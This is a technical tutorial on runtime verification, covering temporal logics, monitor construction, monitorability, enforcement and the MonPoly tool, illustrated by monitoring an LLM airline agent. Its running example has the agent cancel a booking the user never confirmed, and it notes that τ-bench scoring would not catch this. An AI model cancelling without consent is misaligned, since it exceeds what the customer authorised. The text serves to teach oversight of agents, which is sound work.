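# Runtime verification: checking what a system did against what it was specified to do

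## Traces, specifications and monitors

Runtime verification checks a computer system by recording what it does while it runs and comparing the record with the system's requirements. The record, called a trace, is an ordered list of events or measurements from one run. The requirements are written as a specification, which divides all possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones. A program called a monitor reads the trace and reports a verdict of "satisfied", "violated" or sometimes, while the run is still going on, "not yet decided". The system can be anything whose behaviour can be recorded over time, such as a Java program, a chip, a network of sensors or a language model that handles airline bookings.

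The name "runtime verification" comes from a workshop that first met in 2001 and became a conference in 2010, according to Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*. They add that research on monitoring is much older, and that other communities do the same thing under other names. Java PathExplorer, an early tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, inserted code into compiled Java programs so that they sent events to a separate monitor. The monitor checked the events against formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. People have used temporal logic for programs since 1977, originally to prove programs correct before running them.

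Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, describe the monitor's task as deciding whether w ∈ ⟦φ⟧, where w is the finite trace observed so far and ⟦φ⟧ is the set of traces that a specification φ allows.

Model checking, the technique from which runtime verification grew, determines whether every behaviour of a model of the system belongs to ⟦φ⟧. This is much harder than checking a single trace. For nondeterministic finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states), model checking is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, whereas checking one trace takes polynomial time. The models also tend to be huge. A proof about a model holds for the real program only as far as the model is accurate, so Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring even properties that have already been proved.

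Testing is closer to runtime verification. A tester chooses inputs in advance, runs the system on them and usually compares only the output with a predicted one. Runtime verification checks whatever run occurs, including its intermediate steps. Some testers supply only the inputs and let a program called a test oracle judge the run, and such a program is nearly a monitor. Oracles and monitors differ mostly in emphasis. Programmers tend to write oracles by hand, while software generates most monitors from a specification, and people who work on monitors seldom worry about choosing inputs that exercise the whole system. Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as passive testing, and as "testing forever" when the monitor ships inside the finished product.

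A clean verdict from runtime verification applies only to the runs that took place. However, monitoring needs no model of the system and can handle behaviour that depends heavily on the system's environment. Both advantages matter for an LLM agent, a language model that acts by calling tools in several steps, because nobody has a usable model of everything it might do and much of what it does depends on what the user types.

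A monitor can work offline, on a finished log, or online, while the system runs. Offline checking can go through the whole trace in any direction and does not slow the system down, but it finds violations only after any damage is done. An online monitor has only the trace so far and must keep up with the system. The strictest arrangement makes the system wait for the monitor after each event, while looser ones let the two run concurrently, so the verdict may arrive late. Runtime verification in the narrow sense ends with the verdict, and blocking or changing an action in response is called enforcement.

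### From a run to true-or-false statements

The software that turns a run into a trace is called instrumentation. In an ordinary program, it may record when the program calls a function, changes a variable or acquires a lock. It records only a chosen set of events, called the alphabet, so the monitor cannot observe anything outside that set.

Take an airline whose agent can look up and cancel bookings. The agent has two rules:

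- **R1**: never cancel a booking before the user has confirmed that cancellation.
- **R2**: look up every cancelled booking afterwards.

In one run the instrumentation records five events, in this order:

look up A, confirm A, cancel A, cancel B, look up A.

The agent handled booking A correctly. It cancelled the booking after the user confirmed, then looked it up again. The lookup at the start doesn't count towards R2 because it came before the cancellation. The agent also cancelled booking B, although the user had confirmed only A, which breaks R1. The trace ends without a lookup of B, which breaks R2 if the run is over.

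A monitor cannot work with sentences like these, so the events first become atomic propositions, statements that are simply true or false at each step. Here there are six: lookup(A), confirm(A), cancel(A), and the same three for B. In the standard set-up, which Leucker, in *Teaching Runtime Verification*, lays out, a trace is a sequence of sets, and each set holds the propositions that are true at that step. The airline trace becomes

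{lookup(A)}, {confirm(A)}, {cancel(A)}, {cancel(B)}, {lookup(A)}.

Each set in this trace contains one proposition. A richer record could also include, for example, whether the customer holds a gold membership at each step, and then several propositions would be true at once.

### Four temporal operators

Ordinary logic can combine the propositions of one step with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Connecting different steps requires temporal operators, which linear temporal logic (LTL) provides. Four of them are enough for most of the rules that follow.

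| In words | Symbol | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G p | p is true at that step and at every later one |
| eventually p | F p | p is true at that step or at some later one |
| p until q | p U q | q is true at that step or a later one, and p is true at every step before that point |
| once p (in the past) | O p | p is true at that step or at some earlier one |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the trace's first step. Many authors write G as □ and F as ◇.

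For booking A the two rules read:

- R1: G(cancel(A) → O confirm(A)). At every step, if the agent cancels A, then the user has confirmed A at some point up to now.
- R2: G(cancel(A) → F lookup(A)). At every step, if the agent cancels A, then a lookup of A follows.

Booking B needs its own copy of each formula. Writing a copy for every booking is impractical when there are two thousand, which is why some logics have variables that range over bookings.

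Writing R1 with "until", as ¬cancel(B) U confirm(B), would be slightly wrong. The formula says that B is not cancelled until it is confirmed, but "until" also requires that the confirmation eventually happens, so the formula is false on a finished run in which B never appears. The usual fix is to use "weak until", which drops that requirement. Small mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to spot in a long specification.

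The letters G and F come from *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Earlier work on correctness had mostly dealt with programs that compute an answer and stop. Pnueli also wanted to cover operating systems, which ideally never stop and are "correct" if, roughly, every request eventually gets a response. He used a fragment of tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic, to write such requirements in the form G(p → F q), which is also the form of R2. His version had no "until" operator and no operators for the past, because he found the future operators adequate for his purpose. He also set aside the question of how long a response may take.

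### Safety and liveness

Also in 1977, Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* separated two kinds of requirement that call for different proofs. A safety property states that something bad never happens; his example is that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the program stopping. In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, Owicki and Lamport describe the good thing as a desirable state that the execution eventually reaches. R1 is a safety rule and R2 is a liveness rule.

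The distinction determines when a monitor can report a violation. Tripakis (2019) gives the exact condition in *Safety and Liveness*. Let L be the set of infinite traces that a rule allows. The rule is a safety property if every trace σ outside L has a finite beginning σ[1..k] such that σ[1..k]·ρ is outside L for every continuation ρ. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix. In the airline trace, the first four events form a bad prefix for R1, because once the agent has cancelled B without a confirmation, nothing it does later can undo the breach.

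R2 has no bad prefix. After all five events, or any number more, the agent could still look up B and satisfy the rule. A live monitor can therefore report the breach of R1 at the fourth event, but it can report a breach of R2 only when the conversation closes, unless the rule has a deadline. This is why many monitors have a third verdict, "not yet decided".

Both rules hold on a run in which the agent cancels nothing. An agent that turns away every customer therefore never violates them, so meeting a specification of this kind is little evidence that the agent is useful.

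### What the trace of an LLM agent holds

Several studies of monitors for LLM agents take their runs from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In this benchmark, one language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent under test serves that customer with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a telephone company and gives the simulated customer tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode.

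A trace from such a test contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls with their arguments, and the tools' results. Yao and colleagues print one airline run in full, in which a customer wants to fly from New York to Seattle. The agent fetches her profile, searches for direct flights, searches for one-stop flights when the direct ones leave too early, and calls the booking tool with the flights, the passenger and the payment as arguments. The tool returns the new reservation. The trace also includes a dozen or so messages in ordinary English between the calls.

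Tool calls are easy to turn into propositions because each has a name and explicit arguments. For example, a call to the cancellation tool for booking B becomes cancel(B). Confirmations are harder because they exist only as text, and something has to read the text and decide what the user agreed to. In the Seattle run, the customer first answers yes to the booking details and asks to pay with two travel certificates. The agent replies that the policy permits only one and proposes a different split, and the customer says yes again. A detector that just looks for the word "yes" would mark the booking as confirmed one exchange too early, before the two had settled the payment.

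τ-bench itself does not score runs by their traces. Its scorer compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues point out the gap themselves: an agent can process a return without asking for confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still get full marks. The same goes for R1. If the customer did want booking B cancelled, the database ends up right and only the order of events shows that the agent never asked.

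### Three causes of a mismatch

Leucker and Schallhart define a software failure as a deviation between the observed behaviour and the required behaviour. A monitor can report a violation because the system misbehaved, because the specification is faulty, or because the record of the system's behaviour is faulty.

Even a fault in the system need not be the agent's. A τ-bench run includes a model that simulates the customer, and that model also makes mistakes. If the simulated customer names the wrong booking, an agent that cancels it has done what the customer asked. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated user in 40% of the shop conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12%. In their telephone domain, where the user's tools and the state of the phone constrain the simulation more tightly, the figures were 16% and 6%.

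Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a property, which is a set of traces, from a specification, which is a text that describes it, and they warn that a specification in English may leave the set unclear. For example, the τ-bench airline policy requires the agent to obtain an explicit yes before any action that updates the booking database, and then lists such actions in brackets (booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, upgrading the cabin and changing passenger details). Cancelling is not on the list, though it is on the corresponding list for the shop. Because a cancellation updates the database, R1 is probably what the policy means, but a reader who takes the list as complete would conclude that cancelling doesn't require a yes. A monitor has to follow one reading or the other.

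Translating a specification into logic can introduce errors. Suppose an engineer leaves out the booking numbers and writes G(cancel → O confirm). The airline trace satisfies this formula because the confirmation of A comes before both cancellations, so the monitor misses the breach. Reference answers are also a kind of specification, and they too contain mistakes. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the latest release of τ²-bench includes more than 75 fixes to tasks in the airline and shop domains, which had 165 tasks between them in the 2025 paper. Before these fixes, the benchmark presumably marked some agents down for correct behaviour.

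The third cause is the record. Events can be missing or in the wrong order, and when a system runs on several machines, the instrumentation can sometimes establish only part of the order. The record can also be accurate but at the wrong level of detail. Bartocci and colleagues use the example of a traffic light with the rule that red follows green. If the instrumentation samples the light at intervals, it may produce "green, green, red", and if it also logs the pedestrian button, "green, button, red". Both traces break the rule when "follows" means "is the very next event", even though the light worked correctly. Whether to blame the record or the rule is partly a matter of taste, since one could either filter out the extra events or rewrite the rule with "until".

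The verdict on booking B would be the same in all three cases. Someone has to read the conversation to find out which one applies. If the user wrote "yes, cancel both", the agent was right and the instrumentation missed half of the confirmation. If the user never mentioned B, the agent was at fault. If B was a duplicate and the airline lets its agents cancel duplicate bookings without asking, R1 needs an exception.

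## What a monitor can conclude before the run is over

LTL gives a formula a truth value on a complete trace, normally an infinite one, while an online monitor has only the events so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, keep the formulas of LTL and give them three possible verdicts on a finite trace u. They call the result LTL3. The verdict on a formula φ is

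- **satisfied** (⊤) if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- **violated** (⊥) if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- **not yet decided** (?) if some continuations satisfy φ and others do not.

A trace with the verdict "violated" is a bad prefix, and a trace with the verdict "satisfied" is a good prefix. Both verdicts are permanent because they hold however the run continues, so the monitor can stop once it reaches either.

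Without booking numbers, the airline trace is look up, confirm, cancel, cancel, look up. Suppose an engineer writes the first rule as "no cancel until a confirm", or ¬cancel U confirm. (Bauer and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising.) After the first event the verdict is open, since the next event could be a confirmation or a cancellation. The confirmation at the second event makes the formula true whatever happens later. At the fourth event, the agent cancels booking B without asking, but the verdict is still "satisfied" because the formula requires only one confirmation before the first cancellation. Fixing the rule properly requires variables that range over bookings.

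The second rule, "every cancel is eventually followed by a look-up", becomes G(cancel → F lookup). Like R2, it has no bad prefix. It also has no good prefix, because the agent could always cancel once more and never look anything up again. Its verdict is therefore "not yet decided" after every event of any trace.

### Building the monitor

Bauer and colleagues turn any LTL formula into a machine that outputs these verdicts. The construction goes as follows.

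1. Translate φ and its negation ¬φ into two Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For ¬cancel U confirm, the automaton waits in one state while no cancellation occurs and can move to a second state on a confirmation, where it stays. The automaton for the negation waits while no confirmation occurs and moves to its second state if a cancellation comes first.
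2. Test every state for emptiness, which means finding out whether the automaton would accept at least one infinite trace if it started there. A search for loops in the automaton's graph does this in linear time. All four states in the example pass.
3. Reinterpret both machines as ordinary automata on finite traces, with the states that passed the test as accepting states. The first now accepts u exactly when some continuation of u satisfies φ, and the second exactly when some continuation violates φ.
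4. Determinise both. A Büchi automaton may have several possible moves on one event, so the deterministic version uses the whole set of states that the original could be in as its single current state.
5. Combine the two into a product machine that runs them side by side. It outputs "satisfied" when the automaton for ¬φ rejects u, "violated" when the automaton for φ rejects u, and "not yet decided" while both accept.
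6. Minimise the product by merging states that no future input can tell apart.

On the airline trace, both automata accept after the look-up. At the confirmation, the automaton for the negation has no available transition, so the output changes to "satisfied". The minimal monitor has three states, one for each verdict. For the look-up rule, neither automaton ever rejects, and minimisation leaves a single state that always outputs "?".

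The property "no cancel until a confirm" produces the same monitor whether the engineer writes it with "until" or "weak until". The two formulas differ only on an infinite run with neither a confirmation nor a cancellation, and no finite trace is enough to establish that neither will ever occur. The choice does matter if the run ends with neither, because that run violates "until" but satisfies "weak until".

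The translation into Büchi automata can make the machine exponentially larger than the formula, and determinisation can add a second exponential. For a formula of length n, the monitor can therefore have 2^(2^O(n)) states. Some formulas need a deterministic monitor of about that size, so a better algorithm cannot remove the bound. Bauer and colleagues tried the construction on 97 formulas from a published survey of specifications that engineers had written for real systems. The monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment, and no LTL monitor had more than six states. But the survey's formulas follow a few simple patterns, so these results are weak evidence about a long policy written as one formula. An implementation can also avoid storing the large machine by postponing determinisation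 and keeping only the set of current states during the run.

Another technique, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each event into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, a look-up leaves ¬cancel U confirm unchanged, and a confirmation turns it into "true". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves this technique sound and complete with respect to the LTL3 verdicts, up to finite traces.

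### How early the verdict comes

An LTL3 monitor reports a violation at the last event of the shortest bad prefix, and satisfaction at the last event of the shortest good prefix. No correct monitor for the same formula can reach either verdict sooner, as long as every infinite continuation counts as possible.

Some other methods report violations later because they look for a prefix that shows, piece by piece through the formula, why the formula fails. Their verdicts therefore depend on how the rule is written. One example is G(p ∨ X false), where X means "at the next step". Since "false" is never true, the formula means the same as G p, and the first step without p violates it. These methods need one more event to report the violation. They never report it for G(p ∨ F false), which also means G p. The LTL3 construction gives the same monitor for all three formulas. Bauer and colleagues concede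 that a user may find its earlier verdicts harder to understand.

A monitor that uses a model of the system can reach some verdicts sooner. Leucker, in *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, describes a predictive semantics that considers only the continuations the model allows. The model must include everything the program can do, but it may also include behaviour the program never shows. Suppose the airline's database deleted each booking on cancellation and made later look-ups impossible. An ordinary monitor would leave the look-up rule undecided after a cancellation, while a predictive one would report a violation at once. Prediction brings back some of the dependence on a model that runtime verification otherwise avoids. Leucker's definition includes an extra verdict for a trace that the model does not allow.

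### Rules that no finite trace can settle

Waiting for a definite verdict is worthwhile only if one is still possible. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace *ugly* for a formula if no finite extension of it is a good or a bad prefix. Following Pnueli and Zaks, they call a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefix. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out that an undecided trace need not be ugly. For example, "no cancel until a confirm" is undecided after the first look-up, but the next event may decide it. For the look-up rule, every trace is ugly, including the empty one, so the rule is not monitorable. Because of the "always", no finite trace can permanently satisfy the rule, and because of the "eventually", none can permanently violate it.

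Every safety property is monitorable. If all continuations of a finite trace u satisfy the property, u is already a good prefix. If some continuation violates it, that continuation has a bad prefix by the definition of safety, so u is already a bad prefix or can be extended to one in finitely many steps. The same argument, with good and bad swapped, works for co-safety properties such as "eventually a look-up", in which every satisfying trace has a good prefix.

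Bauer and colleagues show that some properties can be monitored even though they are neither safety nor co-safety, using the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. For example, let p mean that the agent only reads data at this step, q that it makes an approved change, and r that a human takes over. The formula allows reading and approved changes until a human takes over, or reading forever. An agent that reads forever satisfies the formula, but no finite part of that run is a good prefix, so the property is not co-safety. It is not safety either, because an agent that makes approved changes forever violates the formula, yet no finite part of that run is a bad prefix. Any undecided run can still reach a verdict at the next step, because a human takeover satisfies the formula and a step that is none of the three violates it.

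The example also shows that one cannot always infer from the absence of an alarm that a run satisfies the formula. The monitor outputs "?" forever for both the reading agent and the changing agent, although only one satisfies the formula. For a safety property, an infinite run with no alarm does satisfy the property, so a long run without an alarm is at least mildly reassuring.

Unmonitorable rules are common. Of the 97 formulas from the survey, 43 gave a monitor with a single state that outputs "?". Developers can detect such rules before deployment. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), once the monitor exists, checking whether it has a state from which no definite verdict is reachable takes only polynomial time.

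The definition is strict, however. If the airline's two rules are joined with "and", a monitor can report a cancellation before any confirmation as a violation of the joint rule. After the first confirmation, only the look-up rule is left, and every trace from then on is ugly. The joint rule is therefore unmonitorable, even though a monitor for it could catch real faults. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses "weak monitorability", a looser notion for properties that fail the strict test but are still useful to monitor. A simpler remedy here is to monitor the two rules separately.

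### What to report while the verdict is open

Once the conversation closes, a monitor can use a finite-trace semantics such as LTLf, which treats the trace as complete. "Always" then means at every remaining step of the trace, and "eventually" means at some remaining step. Every formula is either true or false, and every property becomes monitorable, as *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) notes. Under this semantics, the airline trace without booking numbers satisfies the look-up rule because the final look-up comes after both cancellations. With the numbers restored, the copy of the rule for B is false.

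LTLf suits a finished log, but during a run its yes-or-no answer can flip. The look-up rule would be true after the confirmation, false after the cancellations and true again after the last look-up. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) objects to this kind of monitor because the user cannot trust a verdict that may change with the next event. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) keeps the finite-trace reading but distinguishes prefixes that are necessarily good, necessarily bad or still able to go either way. Under that scheme, the look-up rule stays open until the end of the conversation settles it.

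Leucker states the two requirements behind these objections. *Impartiality* rules out a definite verdict while some continuation of the run would lead to a different one. *Anticipation* requires a definite verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. LTL3 meets both requirements, but its inconclusive verdict, "?", covers very different situations. The monitor outputs "?" after a cancellation, when the agent still has to do a look-up, and also after the look-up, when nothing more is required.

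The four-valued logic RV-LTL splits the "?" into "potentially true" and "potentially false". An RV-LTL monitor runs an LTL3 monitor and a finite-trace monitor in parallel. It reports the LTL3 verdict if that is definite, and otherwise gives the finite-trace verdict as a provisional one. For the look-up rule, "potentially false" means that a look-up is outstanding. The provisional verdict can flip as often as the LTLf verdict does, but users can see from its label that it may change.

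Robust LTL tries to extract more from the formula itself. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, start from specifications that promise something about the system provided that its environment behaves. In ordinary LTL, if the promise is "always a implies always b", a single failure of a frees the system from every duty concerning b. They wanted small violations of the assumption to excuse only small violations of the promise, so they grade the ways in which "always p" can fail. From best to worst, the grades are:

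- 1111: p is true at every step.
- 0111: p fails only finitely often.
- 0011: p is true infinitely often and fails infinitely often.
- 0001: p is true only finitely often, but at least once.
- 0000: p is never true.

The four bits are the truth values of G p, F G p, G F p and F p. Mascle and colleagues build a monitor for this logic by giving each bit its own three-valued verdict. Their example is a drone that should be stable throughout its flight. If take-off is shaky, an LTL monitor reports a violation and gives no further information for the rest of the flight. The robust monitor outputs 0???, then changes this to 0??1 once the drone has been stable.

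All 97 formulas from the survey are monitorable under the robust semantics, including the 43 that are unmonitorable in LTL. The worst-case monitor size is still doubly exponential, and on the 54 formulas that both methods can monitor, the robust monitors were about 1.5 times as large on average. But Mascle and colleagues call a formula monitorable if, from every prefix, at least one of the four bits can still become definite, and that bit may carry very little information. For "always eventually s", the only possible outputs are ???? and ???1, and the second means only that s has happened at least once. For the airline's look-up rule, the output is ???1 from the first event on, because no cancellation was waiting for a look-up at that step, and it never changes. The negation of "always eventually s" is unmonitorable even under the robust semantics.

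The table compares the outputs for the look-up rule, without booking numbers.

| Event | LTL3 | LTLf, if the run ended here | RV-LTL | Robust LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up | ? | true | potentially true | ???1 |
| confirm | ? | true | potentially true | ???1 |
| cancel | ? | false | potentially false | ???1 |
| cancel | ? | false | potentially false | ???1 |
| look up | ? | true | potentially true | ???1 |

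For a rule of this form, the four-valued verdict is the most useful one during the run. Robust LTL is more useful for "always" rules that a system can break and then resume following, as in the drone's case.

### Rules about the past

Many rules never need an open verdict because they concern only what has already happened. R1 in its original form, with the operator "once", is one of these. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, give an algorithm for such rules, which they wrote for Java PathExplorer. It relies on the fact that the value of a past-time formula depends only on the current event and on values from one step earlier:

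- "once p" is true now if p is true now, or if "once p" was true one step ago.
- "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true one step ago.

For booking B, the whole monitor for R1 is

```
confirmed ← false
for each event:
    confirmed ← confirm(B) or confirmed
    if cancel(B) and not confirmed: report a violation
```

In the airline trace, `confirmed` is still false when the agent cancels B, so the program reports the violation at the fourth event. It has to store one bit about the past for each booking.

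For a general formula, the algorithm numbers all the subformulas so that each has a higher number than the formula that contains it. It keeps two rows of bits, `now` and `pre`, each with one bit per subformula. At each event it fills in `now` from the highest number down, so that the parts of a formula are evaluated before the formula itself. It reports a violation if the bit for the whole formula is 0, then copies `now` into `pre` before the next event. Havelund and Roşu work through a rule with nine subformulas: whenever p becomes true, q has been true in the past, and since then "r or s" has not stopped being true. That monitor needs 18 bits, however long the trace gets. The running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula. The algorithm avoids the double exponential, but its task is narrower than an LTL3 monitor's, since it only checks whether the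 formula is true at the current step.

Even without booking numbers, "since" can express a stricter version of R1 in which each confirmation covers only one cancellation. The rule is that at every cancellation, "no cancel since a confirm" was true one step earlier. On the airline trace, this formula becomes true at the confirmation and false at the first cancellation, so the monitor allows the first cancellation and catches the second. This is only a partial repair, because the monitor raises a false alarm if the user confirms A and B together and the agent then cancels both, and it reports nothing if the user confirms A and the agent cancels only B.

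Rules about the future can sometimes take this form too. If the instrumentation records the end of the conversation as an event, R2 becomes the rule that "no look-up since a cancel" must be false for every booking when that event occurs. The rule is then a safety property, and the monitor needs a few bits per booking.

### From detecting violations to preventing them

A monitor that can interfere with the run may be able to prevent a violation. The classical results on this come from computer security and depend on what the monitor can do.

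Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that observe each step a program is about to take and can terminate the program before that step happens. He argues that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor sees a single run, so the policy must judge each run separately. This excludes some information-flow policies, because whether one value leaks into another can depend on what would have happened in other runs. The monitor also cannot know the future, so if the run so far is unacceptable, it must stop the program even if a later step would have made the run acceptable, because the program might halt before reaching that step. The monitor must also reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define a safety property.

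A monitor of this kind can enforce R1 by stopping the agent just before it cancels B. It cannot enforce R2, because stopping an agent that still has to do a look-up prevents the look-up. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a seller must deliver what a customer has paid for. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver after the payment, but the seller may still do nothing.

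Some safety properties cannot be enforced by stopping the program. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a breach can be observed and cannot be undone. But time keeps passing after the program stops, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit were a number of program steps instead, the monitor could prevent a breach by halting the program. Similarly, if an airline's rule is that the agent must answer within a minute, a monitor can detect a late answer but cannot prevent one by stopping the agent.

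In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study a stronger monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress the program's actions and insert its own. They require the monitor to be *sound*, meaning its output always obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning it preserves runs that already obey the policy. Without transparency, a monitor could satisfy most policies by blocking everything.

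An edit automaton can hold actions back while letting the program continue as if they had taken place. When the sequence it is holding becomes acceptable, it releases the actions in their original order. For the look-up rule without booking numbers, the monitor would withhold a cancellation, report to the agent that the cancellation had succeeded, and release it when the agent requested the look-up. If the agent never requested the look-up, the cancellation would never happen and the output would still obey the rule.

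This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. During an acceptable run, the monitor can therefore repeatedly release what it holds. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties. If the empty run is acceptable and the monitor can compute whether a finite run is acceptable, then, apart from one corner case, renewal properties are exactly the properties that an edit automaton can enforce while leaving every acceptable run unchanged.

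With booking numbers, the look-up rule no longer has this status. An agent that never stops working and always has a booking waiting could act in this order: cancel 1, cancel 2, look up 1, cancel 3, look up 2, cancel 4, look up 3, and so on. Every cancellation gets its look-up, so the run obeys the rule. But after the first cancellation, at least one look-up is always outstanding, so the monitor can never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, which an edit automaton can enforce only if there is just one resource. Real conversations end, which removes the problem in theory, but the monitor might still hold every cancellation until the end.

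A more practical monitor would insert a look-up after each cancellation. This changes runs that were already acceptable, so it fails transparency in the strict sense. Ligatti and colleagues also give a looser definition that compares runs only up to an agreed equivalence, which allows such a monitor if the airline regards extra look-ups as harmless.

To hold actions back, the monitor must also be able to fake their results. Ligatti and colleagues give sending an email as an example where it can't, because the program may wait for a reply that won't come unless the email is actually sent. Time-dependent actions cause similar trouble. If the airline refunds only cancellations made within 24 hours, a cancellation released after the deadline is no longer the action the agent asked for. Many of an LLM agent's tool calls act on outside systems in this way, so blocking a call is often easier than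 pretending it succeeded.

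## Rules about particular objects and elapsed time

The monitors so far either ignored booking numbers, and so missed the unconfirmed cancellation of B, or used a separate copy of each formula for every booking. Ignoring names can also cause false alarms. *Specification-based Monitoring in C++* (Havelund, 2022) gives the example of a planetary rover whose commands must each succeed. One version of the rule forbids any new command until the last one has succeeded. A more lenient version needs the commands' names, because it forbids only sending the same command again before it has succeeded. It allows an order to take a picture while the rover is still turning.

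Separate copies require someone to list the objects in advance, but an airline issues new booking numbers all day, and an agent that makes payments may encounter an account number nobody has seen before. LTL also has no clock, so a confirmation from last month satisfies R1 just as well as one from the previous message.

### Metric first-order temporal logic

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables, quantifiers and time limits to temporal logic. An event now has a name and arguments, as in cancel(B), and a formula can contain the predicate cancel(b), where the variable b stands for any booking. A trace is a sequence of pairs (τᵢ, Dᵢ), where the timestamp τᵢ is a whole number, here in seconds, and Dᵢ is the finite set of events at position i. Timestamps never decrease, but neighbouring positions may share a timestamp if the system's clock is too coarse to separate them.

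A formula's truth depends on the position i and on a valuation v, which gives each variable a value. The notation v, i ⊨ φ means that φ is true at position i under v. The main clauses below follow *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, by Basin, Dietiker and colleagues, which applies the monitor MonPoly to a blockchain platform.

| Formula | Condition for v, i ⊨ formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| cancel(b) | cancel(v(b)) ∈ Dᵢ | the agent cancels this booking now |
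| ¬φ | not v, i ⊨ φ | φ is false now |
| ∃b. φ | v[b ↦ x], i ⊨ φ for some value x | φ is true now for at least one value of b |
| φ S[m,n] ψ | for some j ≤ i: v, j ⊨ ψ and m ≤ τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ n, and v, k ⊨ φ for all k with j < k ≤ i | ψ was true between m and n seconds ago, and φ has been true ever since |
| φ U[m,n] ψ | for some j ≥ i: v, j ⊨ ψ and m ≤ τⱼ − τᵢ ≤ n, and v, k ⊨ φ for all k with i ≤ k < j | ψ will be true between m and n seconds from now, and φ is true until then |

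The other operators are abbreviations. "For all b, φ" means that no b makes φ false. O[m,n] φ means "true since φ" and F[m,n] φ means "true until φ", both with the same limits. The upper limit n can be infinite.

Suppose the airline requires a confirmation of the same booking within the ten minutes before each cancellation. The rule is

G ∀b. (cancel(b) → O[0,600] confirm(b)).

One formula now covers every booking, including those that do not exist yet.

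### How MonPoly finds violations

MonPoly does not try each possible booking in turn, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many strings. It negates the rule and searches for the values that make the negation true, as Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain. The user drops "always" and "for all b" and gives the program

```
cancel(b) AND NOT ONCE[0,10m] confirm(b)
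```

At each position, MonPoly computes the values of b that satisfy this formula. Each value identifies a booking that violates the rule, so MonPoly reports the booking as well as the time.

The program treats the formula as a tree and evaluates it from the leaves up. Each part produces a table with one column per variable. A predicate's table lists the arguments of the matching events at the current position, and the logical operators become standard database operations. "And" becomes a join, which combines rows that agree on their shared variables. For example, suppose the airline forbids refunds to accounts that someone has reported as stolen. If the table for refund(b, p) holds the row (A, 771) and the table of stolen accounts holds 771 and 802, the join gives (A, 771), a refund that breaks the rule. "And not" removes the matching rows, "or" takes the union of two tables, and "there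 exists" deletes a column.

The temporal operators need memory. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, work through a rule of the same shape as the ten-minute one. Applied to bookings, the monitor keeps a table S of pairs (τ, b), where τ is the time of the latest confirmation of b, and does the following for each new entry in the trace:

1. Find the bookings that the user confirms at this position.
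2. Delete from S every pair more than 600 seconds old and every older pair for a booking that the user has just confirmed again. Add the new confirmations with the current timestamp.
3. Read off the bookings in S. These are the values that satisfy ONCE[0,10m] confirm(b).
4. Find the bookings that the agent cancels at this position.
5. Report the bookings from step 4 that are missing from step 3.

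With invented timestamps, the airline trace gives this result.

| Seconds | Event | Table S after the event | Bookings cancelled now | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | look up A | empty | none | nothing |
| 120 | confirm A | (120, A) | none | nothing |
| 240 | cancel A | (120, A) | A | nothing |
| 300 | cancel B | (120, A) | B | **B** |
| 780 | look up A | empty | none | nothing |

At second 300, S contains A but not B, so the monitor reports B. At second 780 the confirmation of A is 660 seconds old and leaves the table. If the agent cancelled A again at that point, the monitor would report it. (By default MonPoly skips events that cannot affect the result, which here include both look-ups. The table shows them as if it had kept them.)

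A second cancellation of A at second 310 would pass, because the rule lets one confirmation cover any number of cancellations within ten minutes. An airline that wants one confirmation per cancellation can add a second rule, whose violations are

```
cancel(b) AND NOT PREV (NOT cancel(b) SINCE confirm(b))
```

PREV means "at the previous position". For SINCE, the monitor also deletes a row when the left-hand condition fails, so A leaves the table as soon as the agent cancels it. Each booking now has its own row, so this rule no longer raises a false alarm when the user confirms A and B together.

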